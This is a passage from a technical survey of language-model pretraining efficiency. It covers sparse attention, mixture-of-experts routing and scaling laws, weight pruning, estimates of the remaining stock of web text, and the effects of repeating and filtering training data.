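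This setting was also very favourable for saving time. The vectors had only 1,024 numbers, so by the ratio n/12d, the comparisons in dense attention would take about eight times as much compute as everything else. Sparse attention would save much less time in a wider model trained on shorter texts.

### How average loss can hide a failure

Average loss is a weak test of long-range reading. If one token in a thousand depends on a distant passage, and sparse attention lowers the model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.1, the average loss rises by only ln(9)/1,000, or 0.0022. The two Lighthouse runs with the same listed settings differed in loss by almost seven times that amount.

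Peng and colleagues also tested whether their models could find a digit hidden among random characters in texts of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. All the models used dense attention during this test.

| Training | Final training loss | Digits found |
|---|---|---|
| Dense throughout | 0.7237 | 72% |
| 1,536 entries, ranked by attention | 0.6881 | 73% |
| 1,536 entries, ranked by vector length | 0.6946 | 65% |
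| 2,048 entries, ranked by attention | 0.6969 | 76% |
| 2,048 entries, ranked by vector length | 0.6921 | 72% |

Each percentage comes from 420 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, models with lower loss were not reliably better at retrieval. The model ranked by vector length with 1,536 entries had a clearly lower loss than the dense model but found fewer digits, and the sparse model with the highest loss found the most.

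*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found a larger gap. One of them, the Funnel Transformer, saves compute by shortening the sequence as it passes through the layers. A Funnel Transformer with 2.9 billion parameters reached the same loss on held-out text, 1.61, as a standard transformer with 738 million. After further training on language tasks, however, it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tests, while the standard model scored 78.3. Sparse attention skips tokens instead of shortening the sequence, but the result still shows that two architectures with the same loss can differ in capability.

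### Whether ignoring tokens can help

Several sparse models, including those with DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention and the fixed pattern of 2019, have had slightly lower loss than their dense counterparts. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible explanation. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens take up more of the total weight as the text grows.

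Suppose one relevant token has a score of 6 and the others have a score of 0. With 1,000 other tokens, softmax gives the relevant token 29 percent of the weight. With 100,000, that share falls to 0.4 percent. A model could compensate by raising the relevant token's score, but if scores stay within a fixed range, the weights must spread out as the text gets longer.

Vasylenko and colleagues replaced softmax with a function called entmax, which can set weights to zero:

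$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ (\alpha - 1)x_i - \tau\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}$$

Here *x* are the scores, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to one. The function becomes more like softmax as α gets closer to 1. With α = 1.5, the value used in the experiments, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the longer example, entmax gives the relevant token all the weight, however many other tokens there are.

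A fixed version of this function can ignore too much because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as a text grows. The researchers therefore added a learned factor that adjusts the scores to the length of the text. They trained models with 420 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, using texts of 2,048 tokens, and tested them on longer texts. They also included softmax with length-adjusted scores in the comparison.

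| Attention weights | Perplexity on scientific papers, 2K tokens | Perplexity on scientific papers, 16K tokens | Hidden items found, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 17.10 | 12.71 | 0.8% |
| Softmax, adjusted for length | 17.02 | 12.31 | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 16.85 | 10.07 | 1.2% |
| Entmax, adjusted for length | 16.86 | 10.01 | 97.4% |

Zero weights account for most of the improvement in perplexity at 16,000 tokens. The adjustment for length mattered much more for finding hidden items, where entmax without it did almost as badly as ordinary softmax. All four models had similar perplexities at the length they were trained on. The experiment is therefore better evidence about handling unusually long texts than about ordinary pretraining.

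It also gives only limited support to methods that skip tokens to save compute. Entmax can drop tokens only after their scores have been computed, and it has no fixed limit on how many it keeps. Always keeping the 32 highest-scoring tokens did much worse than softmax on one task and much better on another. In the first, small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens had to match queries with stored items in sequences of 256. The fixed selection got 6.2 percent right, compared with 100 percent for softmax. But when the task was to reverse a sequence of 128 tokens, the fixed selection scored 98.7 percent and softmax scored zero.

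### A lower curve or a steeper one

If sparse attention does keep quality, its long-term value depends on whether it only lowers the scaling curve or also changes the exponent.

Tay and colleagues found that some architectures improve more than others as models grow, so the best design at small sizes may not be the best at large ones. They trained more than 100 models, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same collection of web text. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, which was designed by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer (2.45 compared with 2.47). At the largest size, its loss was higher (1.55 compared with 1.49), even though it used slightly more compute.

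The most relevant architecture in the study was Performer, which approximates attention using computation proportional to the length of the text. When Performer grew from 224 to 739 million parameters, its loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16, while the standard transformer's loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61 over nearly the same range of sizes. This suggests that methods that reduce the computation in attention may benefit less from scale, but it doesn't measure current sparse methods, because Performer does not select tokens. All the models were trained for the same number of steps regardless of size, so their scaling slopes are not comparable with the exponents from Chinchilla.

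Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so the benefit of switching grew.

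Gundlach and colleagues removed several changes made to the transformer since 2017, including newer activation functions and position encodings, and found that its scaling exponent hardly changed. By extrapolating their results and adding estimates from other papers, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose value depends on compute: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and Chinchilla's better division of compute between parameters and data.

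Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers an enormous range, and they did not test sparse attention. Still, their findings make a steeper scaling curve the less likely result of any new change to the transformer, and there is little direct evidence that sparse attention produces one. MoBA's fitted exponent was slightly better than dense attention's, but the fit used five small models. In the CoWindow experiments, sparse and dense models had similar perplexity at every size, which suggests that sparse attention saved compute with little change in what the models learned.

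That saving may shrink as models grow. At a fixed context length, comparisons take a smaller share of the compute in a wider model, because the ratio n/12d falls. CoWindow saved 28.5 percent in a model with vectors of 5,120 numbers and texts of 32,768 tokens. The same calculation gives 15 percent with GPT-3's vectors of 12,288 numbers. The percentage holds steady only if context length grows as fast as model width.

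### Removing obstacles to more compute

The blog post *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) argues that architecture research is valuable mainly because it finds and removes obstacles that would stop a larger model from learning effectively. Comparing losses at equal compute, it argues, misses this purpose. On this view, smooth scaling laws appear only once developers have removed all such obstacles. The obstacles begin as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale, so an experiment on a small model may show little benefit from removing one.

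One example is limiting the lengths of queries and keys before the model compares them. This has little effect on the loss of small models, but it prevents very large attention scores that can make training large models unstable. The transformer itself is the clearest case. LSTMs had trouble learning from distant text because the training signal faded as it passed back through many steps, and attention gave that signal a direct route. This fits the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

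Sparse attention is meant to make long texts less demanding to process. Current chips can store data more easily than they can move it or compute with it, so they suit a model that keeps a large cache but reads little of it. For the same reason, they suit models that store many parameters but use only some at a time.

If this argument is right, then at short contexts sparse attention only needs to match the loss of dense attention. Its benefit would come from training on texts and carrying out tasks that would take too much compute with dense attention. That would make it more useful for scaling context length than for scaling parameters or the amount of web text, since much pretraining still uses texts of a few thousand tokens.

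*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* predicts that current sparse methods will allow contexts of more than 10 million tokens before decoding becomes a serious limit, even though the indexer's work still grows quadratically. The prediction doesn't cover quality, which none of the controlled comparisons tested beyond about 128,000 tokens. At that length, the 14-billion-parameter CoWindow model scored 13 percent on word counting and its dense counterpart scored 6 percent, so some tasks are too hard for both kinds of attention well before 10 million tokens.

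## Sparse weights: mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation in its feed-forward layers rather than in attention. It splits each of these layers into many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

This saving per token does not depend on the length of the text, because a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. In a standard layer with vectors of length d, the feed-forward part has 8d² parameters and takes 16d² operations per token. In a dense model of GPT-3's width, the feed-forward part accounts for 66 percent of all computation at 2,048 tokens, 35 percent at 131,072 and 8 percent at about a million. Sparse weights therefore save the largest share of computation in ordinary pretraining, where sparse attention helps least. On very long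 texts, attention takes most of the computation, but sparse weights still save as much per token, so developers of long-context models have reason to use both.

### From router scores to the layer's output

A small component called the router chooses the experts. It multiplies the token's vector h by a learned matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the result is

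$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here $s(h)$ denotes the scores, $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert i, and $g_i(h)$ is its weight, which softmax computes from the scores. Many models also have one or two shared experts that process every token.

As with selecting tokens in sparse attention, backpropagation provides no direct signal about the experts that the router did not select. It provides an indirect one through the weights on the chosen experts. If giving a chosen expert more weight would have lowered the loss, training raises that expert's score. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, note that this adjusts the weights and not the choice itself, but find it effective. They compared it with assigning experts by a fixed rule based on the token's number in the vocabulary, and with training the router by reinforcement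 learning, using a reward for predicting the next token well. The weighted method had the lowest loss at every model size.

### Balancing the load

Without load balancing, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, while the others learn little. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest chip.

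A common remedy is to add a term to the training loss that penalises uneven use. Another is to add a bias to each expert's score, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for neglected ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses a bias of this kind, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). Its router turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, adds the bias, and selects the top 16 experts. It then computes the weights from the scores without the bias. An invented example with four experts, of which the layer runs two, shows the effect:

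| Expert | Score | Bias | Score for selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | not selected |
| B | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | not selected |

Expert A has the highest score, but it is overloaded, so the token goes to B and C. Their weights are 0.70 and 0.65, each divided by the sum of the two, 1.35.

Developers could balance the load exactly by assigning each expert a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. But whether an expert processed a given token would then depend on later tokens in the text, which don't exist yet when a model is generating.

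### Total and active parameters in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, gives enough detail to count the parameters. The model represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers and has 61 layers. One layer has an ordinary feed-forward part. Each of the other 60 has 384 experts plus one shared expert, and the router selects 8 of the 384 for each token.

An expert contains three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44.0 million parameters. The count then runs as follows:

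- All experts: 385 × 44.0 million × 60 layers = 1,017 billion parameters.
- Experts that run for one token: 9 × 44.0 million × 60 layers = 23.8 billion parameters.

Moonshot reports 1.04 trillion total parameters, so the experts make up about 98 percent of the model. Of the 32.6 billion active parameters it reports, roughly 9 billion are outside the experts, mainly in attention and the vocabulary.

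Compute depends on the active parameters. K2 uses about two operations per active parameter, or 65 billion per token, plus the comparisons in attention. A dense model with as many total parameters would need 32 times as much compute. Training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Chinchilla. The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for such a model because it can be calculated with either active or total parameters. K2 was trained on 475 tokens per active parameter, or 15 per total parameter.

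K2 has more experts than DeepSeek-V3, whose design it largely follows, and K3 has more again:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Inactive share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 94.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 | 96.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 96.3% |

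*Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. That gain reflects all the changes combined, including new attention layers and better data, so the extra experts may account for only a small part of it.

### Whether the advantage shrinks as models grow

Clark and colleagues, at DeepMind, published the first large study of how these models scale. They trained 168 models, covering six sizes, three routing methods and up to 512 experts per routed layer. The largest had 200 billion parameters in total. Each token used one expert in every second feed-forward layer, and every model trained on 130 billion tokens. Apart from a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, they fitted

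$$\log L = a \log N + b \log E + c \log N \log E + d$$

N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. For the best routing method, a = −0.082, b = −0.108, c = 0.009 and d = 1.104, with logarithms to base 10. Loss scales with the number of experts as E to the power of b + c log N. Because c is positive, adding experts helps less in larger models. At 100 million active parameters the exponent is −0.036, so doubling the experts lowers the loss by 2.5 percent. At 10 billion it is −0.018, and doubling them lowers the loss by only 1.2 percent. The exponent reaches zero at 937 billion active parameters, beyond which adding experts would not help. For the other two routing methods, it reaches zero at about 85 billion.

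These limits are hard to interpret because the amount of training text was fixed. A model with 937 billion active parameters would have been trained on 0.14 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Clark and colleagues expected the limits to rise with more training.

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both the amount of text and the size of the experts. Experts in earlier models were usually as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer, but Krajewski and colleagues split each one into G smaller experts and ran G times as many per token. This keeps the number of active parameters the same but lets the router combine experts in many more ways. With G = 16, for example, 64 large experts become 1,024 small ones, and each token uses 16 of them instead of one.

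They ran over 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and 16 to 130 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L = \left(a + g\,G^{-\gamma}\right)N^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c$$

N is the total number of parameters, active or not. The constants are a = 18.1, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, α = 0.115, b = 30.8, β = 0.147 and c = 0.47. Increasing G from 1 to 16 reduces the part in brackets from 20.2 to 18.5, which lowers the error from limited model size by 8 percent. Infinitely fine experts would lower that error by only 10 percent from its value at G = 1.

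For dense models, the exponent was slightly higher for parameters (0.126) and lower for tokens (0.127). A dense model therefore eventually performs better if only the model grows and the text is fixed, as Clark and colleagues had predicted. If the text grows too, the mixture of experts benefits more from the additional text. Krajewski and colleagues calculated that a well-configured mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that at 10²⁵ FLOP the dense model would need more than 40 times as much.

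The explanation for the earlier result is convincing, but the fortyfold saving is much less certain. The largest models in the study had under 100 million active parameters, and the longest runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP. The fortyfold estimate is an extrapolation to roughly 100,000 times that much compute. It also counts only arithmetic, not training time. In a test that measured training time on A100 chips, G = 8 did better than G = 16 because scoring so many experts took too long.

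### How sparse a model should be

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied the share of inactive experts from 0 to 98 percent, using budgets of 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. With no limit on the total number of parameters, sparser models had lower loss at every budget. The best sparse models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, so they could process more tokens with the same compute. The benefit of sparsity was about the same at all budgets, whereas Clark and colleagues had predicted that it would shrink and Krajewski and colleagues had predicted that it would grow. But the budgets covered only a thirtyfold range, which is too narrow to show a slow change in either direction.

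When total size is limited, however, in practice by available memory, the best level of sparsity depends on that size. Models with up to about 500 million parameters usually did best when fully dense, since making them sparse left too few active parameters. Larger models did best with more sparsity. At a given total size, a larger budget favoured less sparsity because it allowed more computation per token. The paper's closing discussion states the opposite about budgets, but its fitted results support the relationship described here.

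Moonshot ran a similar test before building K2. It kept 8 selected experts and one shared expert, and varied the ratio of total to selected experts from 8 to 64. A model with a ratio of 48 reached a validation loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than one with a ratio of 8, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Each doubling of the ratio from 8 to 32 thus saved about 18 percent of the compute but nearly doubled the memory that the experts occupied. The loss was even lower at 64, but Moonshot chose 48 to limit the strain on its infrastructure.

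In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (August 2026), Sarkar, Tang and Zha of Amazon estimated how much that strain slows training. They fitted a scaling law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. When they counted only arithmetic, they found, like Abnar and colleagues, that loss kept falling up to the sparsest models they could reliably predict, which had 98.5 percent of their parameters inactive. They then estimated how fast real hardware would train each model. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one, and the design with the finest experts took 2.7 times as long as the one with the coarsest.

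They therefore looked for the lowest loss for a given number of chips and days. For 32 chips and five days, the best model was less sparse than the limit, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest model's. For 256 chips and 20 days, the best design had 96 experts per layer, selected two, and left 95.6 percent of its parameters inactive. It would run the chips at only 12 percent of their peak speed. A denser design would complete 58 percent more useful operations in the same time but still end with a higher loss, so high chip utilization is a poor goal on its own.

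The second search extrapolated about 150-fold beyond the largest run behind the scaling law, and its result applies to one type of chip and one set of software. Sarkar and colleagues did check the method by training models with up to 250 billion parameters. The models ranked differently by hardware use than by arithmetic, as predicted. The researchers' optimum is also close to the sparsity of K2 and K3, although Moonshot worked under different constraints.

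These experiments do not settle whether experts make the scaling curve steeper or only lower it. The growing savings that Krajewski and colleagues project would require a steeper curve, whereas the constant benefit that Abnar and colleagues measured suggests one that is only lower. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives theoretical conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants rather than the exponents.

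### Memory and communication

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, because the router may send the next token to any expert. At two bytes per parameter, K2 takes up 2.1 terabytes, which fills 26 A100 chips without counting the KV cache. A dense model with the same number of active parameters would fit on one A100.

The model also loses much of its advantage in memory traffic when it serves many users. For a single token, the chips read only 8 of the 384 experts in each layer. If 128 users each generate a token at the same time, and routing is even and independent across tokens, about 93 percent of the experts receive at least one token. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model, yet each expert processes fewer than three tokens on average, too few to use the arithmetic units well. With larger batches, the chips process more tokens for each expert they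 read, but these batches require more users and a larger cache.

With the experts on different chips, each token's vector has to travel to its selected experts and the results have to come back. In K2, this takes up to 8 × 7,168 numbers each way in each of 60 layers, or about 14 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading experts over more chips helped within one machine of eight chips but hurt across machines, where connections are slower.

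*LatentMoE* (2026), from NVIDIA, argues that memory and communication are often the main bottlenecks when users want fast answers, so developers should compare accuracy per parameter as well as per operation. K3 uses a version of the paper's proposed design. Before the selected experts run, one matrix shortens the token's vector from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers, and another restores its length afterwards. This halves the size of each expert's matrices and the amount of data sent to and from the experts.

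Mixture-of-experts models are also difficult to train. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the router can send a token to a different expert and abruptly change the output. The experts also change during training, so the best expert for a token keeps changing while the router learns to choose it. Abnar and colleagues stabilised training with one penalty for uneven loads and another for very large router scores. Clark and colleagues found the router trained by reinforcement learning less robust than the weighted router because its training signal was noisier. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* finds that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when developers repeat the training text.

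### Recalling facts and reasoning

Extra experts let a model store more information without adding computation for each token. They might therefore help a model recall facts more than they help it work through a problem. Abnar and colleagues tested this by comparing models with different sparsity but the same pretraining loss. The models scored about the same on tests of world knowledge and language understanding. The denser models did better on reading comprehension tests, including SQuAD and CoQA, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read.

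Abnar and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, in which adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models. The study compared models with equal total parameters, so the dense models used much more compute per token. The result shows that inactive parameters are a poor substitute for active ones in reasoning, but it does not show that a sparse model reasons worse than a dense model with equal compute.

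Mixtures of experts may also be able to overcome this disadvantage. When Abnar and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, mixtures of experts improved more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Each written token gives the model another round of computation, which suits an architecture that uses little compute per round. Their models were small, though, and they called for further tests of whether low compute per token was the cause.

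### Setting individual weights to zero

An older way to make weights sparse is to set most of the individual weights to zero. In a common version, called magnitude pruning, the developer trains a dense model, removes the weights closest to zero, and continues training so that the remaining weights can compensate. Researchers call the result unstructured sparsity because the zeros can be anywhere in a matrix.

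Pruning saves memory because the model uses the same remaining weights for every token and can discard the rest. A mixture of experts chooses which weights to use for each token, so it has to keep them all, but it gains capacity for the same computation. The two methods may still scale in similar ways. Frantar and colleagues, whose work both Krajewski and Abnar cite, derived the best level of pruning for a given compute budget, and Abnar and colleagues note that a scaling law of the same form as their own also describes pruned models.

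Experts have suited hardware better than scattered zeros, which, like scattered tokens in attention, are hard for a chip to skip. Suppose that 90 percent of a matrix's weights are zero, in random places, and the chip works in blocks of 16 × 16. The chance that a block contains only zeros is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion, so the chip can skip almost no blocks. A program could instead store only the nonzero weights and their positions, but this requires slow, scattered memory reads, and the positions take up space. If each weight and each position needs two bytes, a matrix that is half zeros takes as much memory this way as it would if stored in full.

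Some chips offer a compromise, such as NVIDIA's A100, which can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at best doubles the speed of the multiplication. Mixture-of-experts layers can save much more computation on ordinary hardware. Such a layer is in effect one enormous feed-forward layer divided into large blocks, called experts, and the chip skips some blocks entirely and multiplies the others at full density. In K2, each block has 44 million weights, and the chip can skip 376 of the 384 blocks for any given token.

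## How much web text there is, and what filtering and repetition do

Sparse weights reduce the computation per token, so a developer can train on more text with the same compute. Without more text, the data term in the Chinchilla formula limits how far the loss can fall. A developer who runs short of text can filter less strictly, train on the same text several times, or generate more with a model.

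### Estimates of the stock

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when training sets would use up the text people have written. To estimate the stock of text, they multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and by the amount an average user writes, then combined the result with other estimates, such as the size of Common Crawl. They concluded that the stock was growing by about 7 percent a year and training sets by more than 50 percent.

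They separately estimated the amount of high-quality text, which they took to be books, scientific papers, news, code, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. The estimate was about 9 trillion words, only a few times the size of the largest training set at the time.

According to its summary *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI revised its forecast in 2024 because of two later findings. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The revised forecast is for the effective stock of text, which accounts for both quality and repetition.

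| Forecast | Stock | When training sets use it up |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 4.6 to 17 trillion words | 2023 to 2027 |
| 2022, all text | 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words | 2030 to 2050 |
| 2024, effective stock | 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens | 2026 to 2032 |

The central estimate in 2024 put the stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with 2028 as the median year in which developers would exhaust it. A compute-optimal training run on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The exhaustion date depends heavily on how far developers train beyond the compute-optimal point. If they use five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, a run needs √5 (about 2.2) times as much text for the same compute, and the forecast moves to 2027. If they use 100 times the optimal number, it moves to 2025.

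### Training sets in 2026

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. That is about 26 trillion words at Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token, well above the top of the range estimated in 2022 for the stock of high-quality text. Training sets therefore outgrew that estimated stock at roughly the predicted time, but they kept growing because the estimate had defined usable text too narrowly.

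The 2024 forecast has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach about 58 trillion in 2026. V4-Pro's training set is smaller than that and equals about a ninth of the estimated effective stock. Even the 45 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which include images, are below the trend.

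Less is known about the largest closed models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. A run of that size would use about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 91 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter. These token counts are estimates from compute, and the size of the real training set could be quite different.

Published totals also reveal little about what the training text contained. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing pretraining details. Of the 27 releases with open weights but limited access to data and code, 23 met the requirement on dataset size, two met the one on languages, and none met the one on the mix of subjects. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. A total such as 33 trillion tokens doesn't show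 how much of the text was new, how much was repeated, or how much a model generated.

If new text ran out, developers could still improve models for a time by making them larger. With the constants used earlier for Gopher and Chinchilla, limited model size causes about 46 percent of the avoidable error at the compute-optimal point. A model of unlimited size would remove that part, the same reduction that 50 times more compute would achieve if text were plentiful. Epoch AI similarly estimates that larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress plateaus.

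Paying people to write more text looks impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens that search engines cannot reach. Adding this text would delay the exhaustion of the supply by only about a year and a half, and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy.

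### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from reading the same text again. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes. In their formula, each further pass is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking values gives the effective amount of data, D′:

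$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of passes. The constant R* determines how quickly repeated text loses value. After R* repetitions, another pass is worth only 1/e, or 37 percent, of the same amount of new text. However long training continues, D′ can never exceed U(1 + R*). D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, and a similar expression reduces the value of parameters in a model that is too large for its data.

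Muennighoff and colleagues found R* to be about 15. The formula then gives these values:

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of the last pass compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 0% |

Training on the same text four times lowers loss almost as much as training once on four times as much text. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion different tokens.

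With many more passes, the formula overestimates the benefit of repetition. Under the formula, an extra pass can never make a model worse, but some models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through because they had begun to memorise their training text.

Repetition also changes how a developer should divide compute. Chinchilla's rule is to increase parameters and tokens about equally, but Muennighoff and colleagues found that when the amount of unique text is fixed, the number of passes should grow somewhat faster than the model. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule recommends, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss. They also found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on natural language.

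The 2024 forecast's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so multiplying it by another factor for extra passes would count that benefit twice.

### Repetition with sparse weights

Sparse weights may make repeated text useful for longer. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models in which up to 94 percent of the individual weights were zero. Their method starts with a sparse network, unlike ordinary pruning. At intervals during training, it removes the weights closest to zero and activates the same number of others at random.

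Wu and colleagues ran 500 experiments with 0.52 to 2.6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 passes over them, and fitted a version of Muennighoff's formula in which R* depends on sparsity. Their model sizes include the removed weights, so the largest size in the fit, 1.92 billion parameters, corresponds to 960 million nonzero weights at 50 percent sparsity. The formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it, and 91 percent when tested on models of up to 7.68 billion parameters.

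R*, the constant that sets how slowly repeated text loses value, rose from 4.4 in dense models to about 6.9 at 50 percent sparsity. At these values, 16 passes over the same text would help a dense model as much as one pass over 5.3 times as much unique text, and a half-sparse model as much as one pass over 7.1 times as much. More passes could raise these multiples to at most 5.4 and 7.9.

The relative improvement is more certain than these values. An appendix to the paper lists 11.1 as the dense constant for repeated text and 4.4 as the constant for excess parameters. If the appendix is right, R* would rise from 11.1 to 17.4, which is still a 57 percent increase. But whether dense models stop benefiting from repetition much sooner than Muennighoff and colleagues found depends on which version is right.

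The best sparse models matched the dense models' lowest loss with 8 to 10 times less compute, counting only operations on nonzero weights. On a chip that cannot skip scattered zero weights, the eightfold saving at 60 percent sparsity would shrink to about threefold. The result may not apply to mixture-of-experts models, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that they overfit repeated text more than dense models do.

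### Better text and better models

Developers have also improved the text itself. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated how much this has contributed to pretraining progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They then trained models using recipes and text from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

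The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included changes to the optimiser, the position encodings and the learning-rate schedule. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to sets such as UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered much larger crawls with a trained classifier. Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the models had learned from different text and comparing their losses would have been misleading.

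At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model trained on the newest text needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score as one trained on the oldest, a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency. Improvements in models gave a 3.7-fold gain. Adding the effects of the two kinds of improvement explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so they were mostly independent. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years.

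This 12-fold gain probably reflects the quality of the text more than its quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText had enough for a single pass. The experiment shows how much a small model can gain from better text selection, but it doesn't test a large model that needs more text than is available.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because small runs cannot show how much mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention and similar changes help make large runs possible. They also suspect that good filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Their largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4, so either effect could change the ratio considerably.

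### Strict filtering or more text

A stricter filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this tradeoff in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered set from this pool, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. The looser RefinedWeb filters kept 13 percent of the text in their sample, and at that rate would keep about 31 trillion tokens of the full pool.

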